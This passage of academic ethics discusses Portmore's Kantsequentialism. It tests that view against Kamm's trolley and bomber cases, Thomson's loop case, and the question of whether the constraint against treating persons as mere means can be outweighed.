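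The same reasoning works better for the repentant bomber than giving extra weight to the present did. By planting the bomb, she has already treated the five as mere means, whether or not it goes off. If she kills the sixth person to stop it, she treats one more person this way, so she must not. This explanation doesn't depend on when the killing happens. Portmore's end also fits Kamm's judgments about her four variations on this case better than time-relative value, which matched only two.

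| Case | Does he treat someone as a mere means by acting? | Kantsequentialism | Kamm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon who caused the five organ failures operates | Yes | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Driver at the wheel turns the trolley toward one person | No | Permitted, if not required | Permitted |
| Driver at the wheel topples the fat man | Yes | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Driver thrown clear uses the switch | No | Permitted, if not required | Permitted |

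Other cases still cause trouble for Kantsequentialism. On the looping track, the bystander seems to need the workman's body to stop the trolley, so the theory apparently forbids him to turn it. Thomson thought he may. Kamm thinks the driver may not use a bomb whose fragments would kill a bystander, but the ban on treating people as mere means does not cover side effects. Katrin has the same problems if her only rule is the Kantian one.

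A critic of Portmore's essay granted that the theory is consequentialist, but said that it "just mimics deontology" by basing its ranking on respect. Katrin could sharpen this objection by arguing that if respect for persons rules out treating them as mere means, it follows at once that the operation is wrong, and the preference in step 4 is another unnecessary part of the argument.

Portmore has a good reply. He thinks respect alone doesn't settle what to do, because an agent also has other ends, such as preventing murders and keeping her promises. She forms her preference by weighing these ends against each other. Katrin should accept that people ought to have such ends, or she can't explain why someone who breaks a small promise to save a life should regret breaking it. She should also accept that, other things being equal, people ought to do what best achieves their ends. Portmore argues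 that these two claims already yield all the plausible verdicts, so it is Katrin's additional constraint that is redundant.

Weighing ends can help even where a rule doesn't settle what to do. Suppose Lupe told people at a party that she would vote for a certain candidate, and there is no fact about whether she was making a promise or a prediction. Then there is also no fact about whether a rule against breaking promises applies to her. But if she weighs her ends, she can give some importance to making sure she has not broken a promise and compare this with the good she could do by voting for someone better.

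But this defense works only if the end of not treating people as mere means can be outweighed. Portmore thinks it can. He holds that you should murder one person if that is the only way to prevent hundreds of murders by others, or perhaps dozens that you would otherwise commit yourself. He rejects Kant's claim that persons have incomparable worth because that claim would forbid using one person even to save billions. So if Katrin is an absolutist, Kantsequentialism doesn't match her verdicts.

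Portmore notes that a consequentialist could match them by giving this end lexical priority over every other, though he finds that implausible. The preference would then still help an agent choose between two risky options, as it helps the doctor choose between drugs. But the surgeon deciding whether to operate would no longer be weighing respect against anything, since no number of lives could outweigh it. Respect for the young man would explain why the surgeon must refrain, and Conrad could leave out the infinite badness of the killing without losing any of the explanation.
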